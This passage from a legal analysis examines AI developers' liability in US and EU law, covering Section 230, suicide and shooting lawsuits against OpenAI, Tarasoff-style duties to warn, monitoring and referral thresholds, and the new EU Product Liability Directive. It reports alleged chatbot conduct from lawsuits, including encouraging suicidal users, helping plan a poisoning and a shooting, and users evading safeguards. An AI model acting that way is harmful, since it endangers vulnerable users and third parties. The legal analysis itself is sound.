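Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about someone on Facebook, that person normally has to sue the user, not Facebook. A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to this protection because its own model composes the answer. The developer could argue that the answer comes from the user's prompt and from other people's writing in the training data, but that requires a very broad reading of "someone else's content". Conway's order doesn't discuss Section 230, and no court appears to have finally decided whether it covers what a chatbot writes.

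Social media companies have a better claim to this defence because their users write the posts, but it has not always worked even for them. In November 2025 a California judge rejected it and sent three cases to trial over whether the platforms' design had harmed young users' mental health, Atkins (2025) reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*. Tech Justice Law's *April 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2026) describes two federal appeals judges elsewhere who wanted their court to reconsider precedents that read Section 230 broadly.

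In March 2026 a jury found that Instagram and YouTube were negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms, and that this was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. McWaters and Stubblefield note that a California judge in the social media litigation had ruled in 2023 that the platforms were not products, but had let negligence claims continue. So the families suing OpenAI may win without persuading a court that ChatGPT is a product. The verdict is still only an indirect precedent, because endless scrolling is easy to separate from the videos, whereas a chatbot's tone is part of what it writes.

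### Free speech and dangerous ideas

That difference helps developers most when the alleged harm comes from ideas. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say ChatGPT raised these subjects unprompted and convinced Mathias that life was suffering.

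If a philosophy book had persuaded him of the same thing, the First Amendment would almost certainly have protected its publisher. OpenAI can argue that the complaint is about ideas, which even Conway kept outside product liability. The family's better argument is that OpenAI let a 15-year-old have long, personalised conversations of this kind without adequate safeguards. A court could act on that argument without declaring any philosophical view defective, because it concerns who could use ChatGPT and how.

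Section 230 and the First Amendment give a company little defense against the states' main claim, which is that its advertising was misleading. A company's advertisements are its own content, which Section 230 doesn't shield, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

### Terms of use, misuse and suicide

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT. It pointed to its terms, which forbid use by minors without a parent's consent and any use for self-harm. It also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. No court has ruled on these defences in the coordinated cases.

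Terms of use may not protect developers. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told KQED in a discussion of a lawsuit against xAI that courts are inconsistent about whether updated terms bind users, and that much depends on what the screen looked like when users accepted them. Minors can often cancel their contracts. Garcia cancelled any contracts her son had made with Character Technologies, and Conway let her claim over his subscription fees and data continue.

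The misuse defence works best when nobody could have expected the misuse. A manufacturer needn't design a ladder to serve as a bridge between two roofs, for example. But OpenAI's terms prohibit self-harm and its software screens for it, so the company plainly expected some users to bring up self-harm. OpenAI could still argue that a particular user worked hard to get around its safeguards, and a jury might then reduce the damages or reject the claim.

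Causation is a harder question when a user dies by suicide, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They make exceptions, for example where the defendant had custody of the person. Families can reply that suicide doesn't break this link when the risk of suicide is what made the company's conduct careless. This argument seems right when a chatbot has encouraged someone who was plainly suicidal, but it is much less convincing when the chatbot repeatedly urged the person to get help, or when the person was already seriously ill and had decided to end their life.

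Conway dealt with suicide mainly as a question of duty, and because the case settled, no jury had to decide what caused Sewell's death. The families suing OpenAI will at least have unusually detailed evidence, because the chat logs record what the user wrote and how ChatGPT replied. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that courts don't always need to understand how an AI system works internally to find its maker at fault. A jury could read months of messages and decide that a reasonable company would have stepped in, without knowing why the model produced its replies. The jury would still have to decide whether stepping in would have saved the person's life.

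## Must a developer watch for dangerous users and warn others?

If a man tells a chatbot that he is going to kill his former girlfriend, the developer may be the only one in a position to warn her. American law doesn't usually require anyone to stop another person's crime, but it makes exceptions, and the victims of several attacks want courts to apply them to OpenAI.

### The general rule and Tarasoff

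People generally have no legal duty to control another adult's conduct or to warn those it endangers. Someone who overhears strangers planning a robbery can do nothing, and the victims can't sue them. The main exception is for special relationships. The Restatement on physical and emotional harm lists parents of dependent children, custodians such as prisons, employers when the job gives an employee the chance to do harm, and mental health professionals. Each must take reasonable care to protect outsiders from the person in their charge.

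Mental health professionals are on the list because of *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision by California's highest court. Lior (2026) recounts the facts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They alerted the campus police, who found him rational and let him go after he promised to avoid her. He then killed her. The court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim must take reasonable care to protect that person. Today 29 states impose such a duty, 17 only permit therapists to disclose a threat, and four do neither.

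Lior wants courts to extend a narrow version of the duty to AI companies, because a company may know something about a dangerous person that nobody else knows, and it doesn't owe its users the strict confidentiality that a therapist owes a patient. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a doctor, and disclosure can hurt them whether or not the law protects the secret. If Lange is right that developers are fiduciaries for their long-term users, a developer that reports one of them faces much the same conflict as a therapist.

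Developers differ from therapists in other ways too. A therapist has training and meets the patient in person, whereas a developer has text from a stranger who may be joking or writing a novel. But the developer also supplies a product that the person may be using to prepare the crime, and can stop supplying it.

Victims don't need to show a special relationship if the developer's own conduct created the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener who found a travelling disc jockey, and a teenager racing to get there forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's highest court held the station liable because its broadcasts had created the risk. A victim's family can similarly argue that ChatGPT helped the killer, which is a different claim from saying that OpenAI failed to call the police. Judge Conway's ruling on duty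 in *Garcia* was also based on the creation of a risk, so it should support the first claim more than the second.

### When someone else commits the crime

The family must also show proximate cause. A deliberate crime by another person often breaks the chain of causation, but not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A security firm that forgets to lock a warehouse can't blame the thieves, because the customer hired it to keep thieves out. By the same reasoning, a developer that carelessly built its safeguards against users planning violence couldn't claim that a violent user was completely unforeseeable. The family would still have to prove that the attack wouldn't have happened without the chatbot.

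A Florida federal court is considering this kind of claim over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She replied in October that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor filed a separate suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

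OpenAI's argument is a good answer to the claim that it should have warned somebody, but a weaker one to the claim that ChatGPT helped the user, because a company can be careless about a product without knowing what any particular customer intends. Much will depend on what ChatGPT told the user. If it gave only general facts that can be found in a library, it is hard to say what OpenAI did wrong.

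James Gates, the alleged victim in the North Carolina case, survived and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 5 November 2026. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, Gates alleges that ChatGPT fed his wife's suspicions about him and then helped her plan to poison him. She had told the chatbot that he might poison her. When she asked whether a plant poison would show up in an autopsy, it allegedly replied that she was asking "for exactly the right reason". Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* adds that the suit accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI says it has banned the user and given information to the police.

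Prosecutors charged the wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. Gates may therefore have to prove that there was a plot before he can blame OpenAI for it, though a civil court requires less proof than a criminal one. It would also be hard to act on such a conversation at the time, because a frightened spouse and a poisoner could ask many of the same questions. But a chatbot can decline to discuss how to hide a poison without knowing which of them is asking.

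### Whether to look at all

American tort law has no settled rule that a company must search its customers' conversations for signs of violence. Federal law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but not to search for it. Many search anyway. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. This is some evidence that a duty to report doesn't deter companies from searching. The comparison with violence is limited, however, because software can match known illegal images with few mistakes, and no equivalent list exists for plans of violence.

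OpenAI also looks for signs of violence. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then review flagged conversations in context, along with any pattern over time, and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. But Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the review team is tiny and can't keep up. If so, OpenAI is collecting warnings faster than its staff can review them, which would be difficult to defend to a jury.

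Developers also publish reports on misuse they have stopped. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute based in Israel. These reports help other companies recognise the same groups. They don't show how much misuse goes undetected, since OpenAI can only report the cases it finds.

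The strongest legal argument against a broad duty is that it might reward ignorance. OpenAI can tell the Florida court that it couldn't have known about the gunman, but it can't say quite the same about the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, because its staff had reviewed that account. If only actual knowledge creates a duty, a company is safer when it doesn't look. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate blindness, and they could rely on the words "should determine" in *Tarasoff* to do so. But a company that fears liability for what it should have known has a reason to read far more of its users' conversations than it needs to.

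This would reduce users' privacy. An AI company holds the legal, medical and romantic worries of millions of people, far more than any therapist does. Lior warns that governments could collect and misuse this information, and that a broad duty might sometimes violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Police already ask for conversations. OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. In the next six months it received 146. A company that collects and labels more suspicious conversations would have more to hand over when it receives such requests.

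A reasonable duty would probably require the developer of a hosted chatbot to run automated checks for serious violence and to employ enough people to review the flagged conversations. It wouldn't require staff to read the rest. Even this limited duty would be hard to apply when people use the model through a deployer's product.

### What counts as knowing

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home and then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

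OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. In June 2025 an automated system detected the shooter's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

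OpenAI knew that a user had written something alarming about violence, but that isn't the same as knowing that she would attack a school. When Lior wrote in April, neither the company nor the authorities had published the conversations, and without them we can't tell whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable. The case against OpenAI is still much stronger than one based on a flag that nobody had read, because people reviewed the account, considered calling the police and decided not to.

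In other suits, the developer allegedly knew less about the danger. A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe says the company once deactivated her stalker's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" but failed to warn the people named in his chats, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Even if that is true, a flag about weapons doesn't show that OpenAI knew he was a danger to her. In a self-harm suit against Google, a father says the company's systems flagged his late son's account 38 times in five weeks. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that Judge Seeborg, who is hearing the Soelberg case, thought a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew of, and that knowing a user may harm himself can differ from knowing he may harm others.

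Courts would do better to ask what a competent reviewer would have concluded than to count flags. Thirty-eight flags may mean that a user was obviously in danger or that the detector was oversensitive, but in either case somebody should have looked into them.

### How many innocent people would a good detector flag?

Very few people plan murders, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who don't. Suppose that a chatbot has a billion users, and that 1,000 of them seriously plan an attack during the year and discuss it with the chatbot. The software flags 90% of those 1,000 and one in a thousand of everyone else. Staff then review each flagged user, recognising 90% of the dangerous ones and clearing 99% of the innocent ones.

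| | Dangerous users | Innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| Using the chatbot | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by the software | 900 | about 1,000,000 |
| Still under suspicion after review | 810 | about 10,000 |

The software flags about 1,100 innocent people for every dangerous one. After a careful review, about twelve innocent people are still flagged for every dangerous one, and 190 dangerous people have been missed.

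All of these numbers are assumptions, and nobody knows the true number of dangerous users. If it were 100, the reviewers would be left with 81 dangerous people and the same 10,000 innocent ones. A better detector would help a lot. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent user in 10,000, about 1,000 innocent users would remain under suspicion, not many more than the 810 dangerous ones. But that accuracy would be hard to achieve, because the software can make a mistake in every conversation. If a user has 200 conversations a year, even the original error rate allows only about one false alarm in 200,000 conversations.

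Reviewing a million flagged users at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or a little over 80 people working full time for a year. A large developer can afford that, so cost is a poor reason not to review them. Deciding what to do about the 10,000 innocent people is harder, and the answer depends on what happens to them next.

### When to restrict or ban a user

If a false alarm only makes ChatGPT more careful about weapons for a while, most of those 10,000 people will hardly notice, so a developer can take small steps on weak evidence. OpenAI announced several on 30 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give more guarded answers when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, and the company plans to let it end conversations in which a user fixates on hurting someone. It will also give users of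 all ages less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that under-18s will get less practical information about weapons.

The limit on past attacks doesn't depend on identifying anyone, so it avoids false accusations. But it makes ChatGPT less useful to historians, journalists and people who work on preventing shootings.

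A ban needs better evidence because it can take away a tool someone uses for work, though the company can reverse it, and OpenAI lets users appeal. A ban's bigger weakness is that it only limits what the model might do for the person. It doesn't make them less dangerous, and the developer can no longer see what they are thinking. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the ban didn't even keep the shooter off ChatGPT. O'Leary admits that the shooter had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public, even though it had a system for detecting banned users who return. The company has promised to improve that system.

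If a reviewer bans a user for apparently planning violence and the company doesn't tell the police, the company should at least have to record why, since it has already decided that the user is too dangerous to serve.

### When to tell the police or a likely victim

OpenAI has lowered its threshold for calling the police. It still looks for an imminent and credible risk to others, but no longer requires the user to have stated the target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account today, and that the company would set up a direct contact with Canadian police.

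This admission could hurt OpenAI in court. Federal courts, like California's, generally don't accept later improvements as proof of negligence. But O'Leary wrote sixteen days after the shooting that the company had brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", so at least some of the change apparently came before the attack. That raises the question of whether OpenAI should have rechecked the accounts it had already banned under the old criteria. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review. Checking a few months of bans for violence would have been much less work than monitoring every user, and the banned users were the ones the company had most reason to worry about.

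The families would still have to prove that a referral in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting the following February. The police might have visited and found nothing they could act on. In *Tarasoff*, the doctors told the police, but the patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff.

In September 2026, another 30 plaintiffs, including school staff and students, joined seven lawsuits by families of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting victims that were already before a federal court in California (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This argument is about where to hold the trial, but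 a Canadian court wouldn't have to follow *Tarasoff*. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

Referrals can work. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her in a car park and said he had bought guns, though his lawyer said he didn't own any. OpenAI's reviewers told the FBI, which alerted local police, who arrested him. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had given a target, a method and a date, which is about as clear as such cases get, and the case would presumably have met the old threshold too.

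OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, so nobody can tell whether 200 is a lot. At that rate OpenAI would refer about 800 people a year, far fewer than the nearly 11,000 still under suspicion in the invented example, so either its threshold is strict or its reviewers see far fewer doubtful cases. OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027. The useful figures in them would be how many referrals led the police to a real threat and how many sent them to the home of someone harmless.

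A mistaken police visit can do serious damage, especially to a person in a mental health crisis. The fear of one may also stop people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may never act on them, and could benefit from a chatbot that suggests a doctor or a helpline, but they may not mention the thoughts if they think doing so could bring the police. Therapists had similar worries about *Tarasoff*. This is a good reason to keep the threshold for referrals high and to publish it, so that people know violent thoughts alone don't meet it, but it doesn't justify staying silent about someone who has named a victim and a date.

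Warning the victim directly is harder. A therapist in California can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police, but a developer may know only the victim's first name from a chat. The police are usually better placed to find the victim and check whether the threat is real. If the threat is specific and imminent and the developer can reach the victim, it should warn them even after calling the police.

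## When is a developer liable under the new European product liability rules?

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product, and a manufacturer that can still update its software remains strictly liable for defects in it. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product and how far its developer is liable for dangers that appear after release, but European legislators have largely settled both questions.

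The new rules are a directive, which tells the EU's 27 member states what their own laws must achieve. It replaces a directive from 1985, and the states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers only products that reach the market on or after that date, so no court has applied it yet.

### Software is a product, but information isn't

Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product. The recitals, the numbered introduction that explains the articles, add that this applies whether the software is on a customer's device or runs in the cloud. So the developer of a hosted model can't avoid these rules by calling the model a service. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals aren't binding.

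If a deployer builds the model into its own product, Article 8 can make both companies liable, the deployer for the whole product and the developer for a defective component. The injured person can claim the full amount from either. The developer has a defence if the deployer's design or instructions caused the defect, for example if the deployer told the model to coach dieters and never mention the dangers of fasting. If the developer is based outside the EU, as most large ones are, the injured person can also sue the product's importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

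Recital 13 may be especially important for chatbots because it excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. Wagner (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, concludes that harmful medical advice from a chatbot therefore falls outside product liability, even if someone becomes ill after following it. Wagner relies on a 2021 judgment of the EU's highest court about an Austrian newspaper. Its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

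Wagner admits that the court's main reason, a sharp line between products and services, is weaker now that the Directive covers some digital services. Wagner also argues that a product safety test is poorly suited to weighing free speech against reputation and privacy. This is a good reason to keep defamation out of product liability, but a much weaker reason to exclude a chatbot's wrong advice about a dose of medicine, where nobody's reputation is at stake. A chatbot also differs from a newspaper because the software produced the bad advice while running, and no author wrote it. Recital 13 mentions damage that software causes "through its execution" as a reason for covering software.

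A court could rule either way. Judge Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia*, between defects in an app and the ideas within it, and that distinction will be just as hard to apply in Europe. The claims most likely to succeed are those in which the software takes a harmful action, such as when an AI agent deletes a family's photographs.

### What safety can the public expect?

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not what the particular user believed. For a general-purpose model, much of this is unclear. Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, so one wrong answer hardly proves a defect. But people can probably expect a chatbot never to encourage a suicidal teenager.

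Warnings protect the developer less than in America. According to recital 31, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. In the invented timeline, a developer that clearly warned about medicine doses on day 91 would still be liable on day 120 if the model was defective and the court treated the dose as more than information.

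Article 7(2) also requires the court to consider how other products will foreseeably affect the product in question. If it was foreseeable that people would connect a model to agent software, the developer can't defend itself just by saying that the model never changed.

Under Article 7(3), a court may not find a model defective solely because a better version exists. Under these rules, OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance wouldn't by itself have shown that GPT-4o was defective, though a claimant could use it as evidence that a safer design was possible. Similarly, under Recital 34, a court takes a recall into account but may not presume from it that the product was defective.

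### As long as the developer can update the model

Under the 1985 rules, a court judges a product's safety as of the day the manufacturer put it into circulation, and the manufacturer escapes liability if the defect probably arose later. Article 11(1)(c) of the new Directive keeps this defence, but Article 11(2) removes it for most software, because the manufacturer can't use it if the defect came from software within its control or from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety".

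Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control of a product if it is able to supply updates, even if it never does. The developer of a hosted model can update it for as long as the model is available. When a manufacturer keeps control after release, the court considers the product's safety at the moment that control ends, instead of on the day of release (Article 7(2)(e)). The Directive lists this as one circumstance among many, whereas the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), makes it the decisive date. Neither text explains what happens when a model injures someone while the developer still controls it, but a court would presumably judge the model as it was on the day of the injury.

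In the invented timeline, the court would consider whether the model was safe enough on day 120 and give little weight to whether thirty days was a reasonable time to prepare a fix. If the weakness had been in the model since day 0, the defect existed at release. If the weakness appeared only because other companies' software made the model more dangerous, the developer's failure to add a filter could count as a failure to provide a safety update.

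Liability for missing updates seems to cover harmful answers, even though recital 51 discusses such updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity. Article 11(2)(c) refers to safety in general, and Article 11(2)(b) covers defects in the software itself. The developer has a better argument against liability when customers run their own copies, since recital 51 excludes liability if the owner fails to install an update. The rules don't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

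According to Recital 51, the Directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, so it allows a developer to leave a dangerous model as it is and pay for the injuries. The Directive provides only for compensation, so a claimant can't use it to have a model restricted or withdrawn.

### When nobody could have found the defect

A developer escapes liability under Article 11(1)(e) if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Under recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge anyone could have accessed, so a developer can't defend itself by showing that its own staff didn't know. If signs of danger appeared in the logs on day 40, the defence is probably lost from then on, even if nobody at the developer noticed until day 90.

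The article refers to knowledge at the time of release "or during the period" of control, so a developer could argue that only knowledge at release matters. This argument will probably fail, because Recital 52 mentions only the period of control and the German bill ties the defence to the moment when control ends. For a hosted model, the defence would then get weaker as researchers learn more. Read literally, the period continues even after the injury, but a court would presumably ignore later discoveries.

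Wagner knows of no German case in 40 years in which a manufacturer succeeded with this defence. AI developers may have more reason to try it, because nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything. The defence would probably be strongest for an entirely new kind of jailbreak, although an attacker's discovery of it suggests that the developer could have found it too.

Countries differ on this point because Article 18 lets a state keep an existing rule that excludes the defence. The law firm Covington (2025), whose survey was current to August 2026, reports that Finland's draft law omits the defence, while nine other states, including Germany and the Netherlands, keep it in their laws or drafts. A state may now abolish the defence only for specific categories of products and for reasons of public interest. A government could try this for AI, but Wagner sees little justification for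 treating particular kinds of product more harshly.

### Getting the evidence

The developer usually holds the evidence about its model, and courts in several European countries have traditionally given claimants little access to such evidence. Once the injured person has shown that the claim is plausible, for example with a chat transcript and a hospital record, Article 9 requires the court to order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Recital 42 extends this to documents that the developer has to compile, which could include a summary of similar complaints. Covington notes that Denmark's draft law expressly allows such orders, while Finland's would limit courts to deciding how companies present existing evidence.

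Article 10 lowers the burden of proof in several situations:

- If the developer withholds evidence that it has to disclose, the court presumes that the model was defective.
- The court makes the same presumption if the model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, possibly including rules in the AI Act, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If the model is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
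- If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the injured person need only show that a defect, or its connection with the harm, is likely.

The last of these presumptions will probably help injured people most in AI cases. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and the injured person doesn't have to explain how the model works. The developer can still rebut any of the presumptions. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's survey, reports that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". Courts may have to decide whether that is allowed, since the Directive generally forbids states from being stricter or more lenient than its text.

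The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the developer has, so a company that deletes its logs every week has less to hand over. Recital 46 partly addresses this problem, since the court should presume a defect if a product couldn't keep logs that the law required. In other cases, careful record-keeping may count against a company, as Google's research into its own models could have done in *Garcia*.

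### Misuse, terms of use and the losses that count

Under Article 13(1), a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce a developer's liability for a defective model. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a security flaw. An AI company would therefore gain much less in Europe than in America from arguing that a criminal broke the chain of causation.

The injured person still has to show that the product was defective, and its use in a crime doesn't prove that. According to recital 31, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration or the way children behave. Fraud and murder are hardly misuse of that kind. A victim could argue that a model with weak safeguards has a vulnerability, like a door lock that opens with any key. That argument is plausible if the safeguards were poor by the standards of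 the time, but less so if the criminal needed weeks to get around them.

The injured person's own fault can reduce or remove compensation under Article 13(2). In a European case like the Raines', OpenAI could therefore argue that the user had worked around its safeguards. But Article 15 would prevent it from using its terms of use to limit its liability.

Only human beings can claim, and only for certain losses. The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of data that isn't used for work, and damage to property unless the property is used only for work. Oddly, a freelancer could claim for a laptop she uses both at home and for work, but not for a file she uses for both. Wagner calls it absurd that when a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a private car can claim for the damage but the owner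 of a delivery van can't.

Recital 24 of the Directive excludes purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination as grounds for a claim on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable if the agent injures somebody, but not if it only loses their money. Victims of AI-written scams could not recover their lost savings under the Directive, and the women whose photographs Grok edited could claim only if a doctor found that they had suffered psychological harm.

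### A model released in June 2026, updated in February and harmful in March

Suppose a developer first offers a hosted model in the EU in June 2026 and updates it in February 2027, and the model injures someone in March 2027. Under Article 2(1), which rules apply depends on when the company placed the product on the market (first supplied it in the EU) or first put it into service there, not on when the injury happened.

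The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only those that reached it after 9 December, while the 1985 rules continued for those that reached it before 9 December, so neither covered a product launched on the 9th. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

If the product is the model the developer first supplied in June 2026, Article 21 keeps it under the 1985 rules. The injured person would have to persuade the court that software was a product under those rules, which was uncertain according to recital 3. The court would judge the model's safety as of June 2026. If the February update introduced the fault, the developer could show that the fault didn't exist in June and would probably win on that point. The injured person also couldn't use the new rules on disclosure and presumptions.

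The update could bring the model under the new rules. Recital 39 treats a substantially modified product as new once it is back on the market, and recital 40 applies the same principle to software updates, dating the new product from the moment of the change. Article 4(18) leaves the definition of a substantial modification to product safety law where that law sets a threshold, as the AI Act may for some systems. Otherwise, a change is substantial only if it passes both parts of a test:

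1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee.
2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

| February update | Is the model now a new product? | Rules for the March injury |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that blocks a jailbreak | No, if it only lowers the risk | 1985 rules |
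| A friendlier tone that turns out to encourage delusions | Doubtful; the risk is higher, but the purpose is the same | Open to dispute |
| The ability to browse the web and make payments unaided | Probably, unless the first risk assessment foresaw it | New rules |
| A different model under the same brand name | Almost certainly | New rules |

Under this test, a developer could keep its model under the old rules by listing every imaginable upgrade in its first risk assessment, so courts should probably require evidence that it actually examined the change. But if the February update creates a new product, the new rules apply to the whole model, and the developer could be liable for a fault that had been there since June. Article 11(1)(g) lets another company that modifies the model escape liability for the parts it didn't touch, but doesn't give the original manufacturer that defence.

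The argument that an update creates a new product isn't certain to succeed, because it rests mainly on recitals and Article 2(1) doesn't mention modifications. But Article 17 supports it, because the ten-year time limit for claims starts again when a substantially modified product reaches the market.

Someone who first subscribed in January 2027 could also argue that their access was a new supply and so falls under the new rules. EU law dates physical goods item by item, so the new rules cover a toaster that the manufacturer first supplies in January 2027, even if its design is years old. But a hosted model has no separate items, and a court may decide that its only supply date is June 2026. An unmodified model would then stay under the 1985 rules for as long as the developer offered it, which would be until about March 2028 if it lasted as long as GPT-4o did in ChatGPT.

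Whichever directive applies, the injured person can also sue under national fault law, which Article 2(4) leaves in place. A fault claim may be the best option over a June model that has had only minor updates. German courts, for example, have long required manufacturers to watch for dangers in products they have sold. Under such a rule, whatever the model's release date, a developer that knew of a danger and did nothing for thirty days would struggle to defend itself.

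### Which countries are ready?

At least four of the 27 EU states have passed laws implementing the new rules. Reed Smith found in late summer that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had passed theirs. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German parliament passed its act in October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it applies from 9 December. Austria will almost certainly be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

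These delays matter to claimants because one private party generally can't enforce a directive directly against another. If the March injury happens in a country that still has no new law, the court would have to start from the old national statute, even if the February update created a new product. It would have to interpret that statute in line with the Directive as far as the statute's wording allows. The injured person might also be able to claim compensation from the state for missing the deadline, but that would require a second, quite different lawsuit.

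### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive leaves to national law

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. Wagner explains that it was meant for harms outside product liability, such as damage to a person's reputation. Claimants would still have had to sue under national fault law, but with access to evidence and some presumptions about causation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

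Wagner thinks the withdrawal was right because ordinary fault law is better at weighing free speech against other people's rights. That may be true of the rules on fault, but it leaves the problem of evidence unsolved. A woman who loses her savings to an AI-written scam and believes the developer ignored warnings has to prove it with whatever access to documents her country allows, while someone injured by the same model could use Articles 9 and 10.

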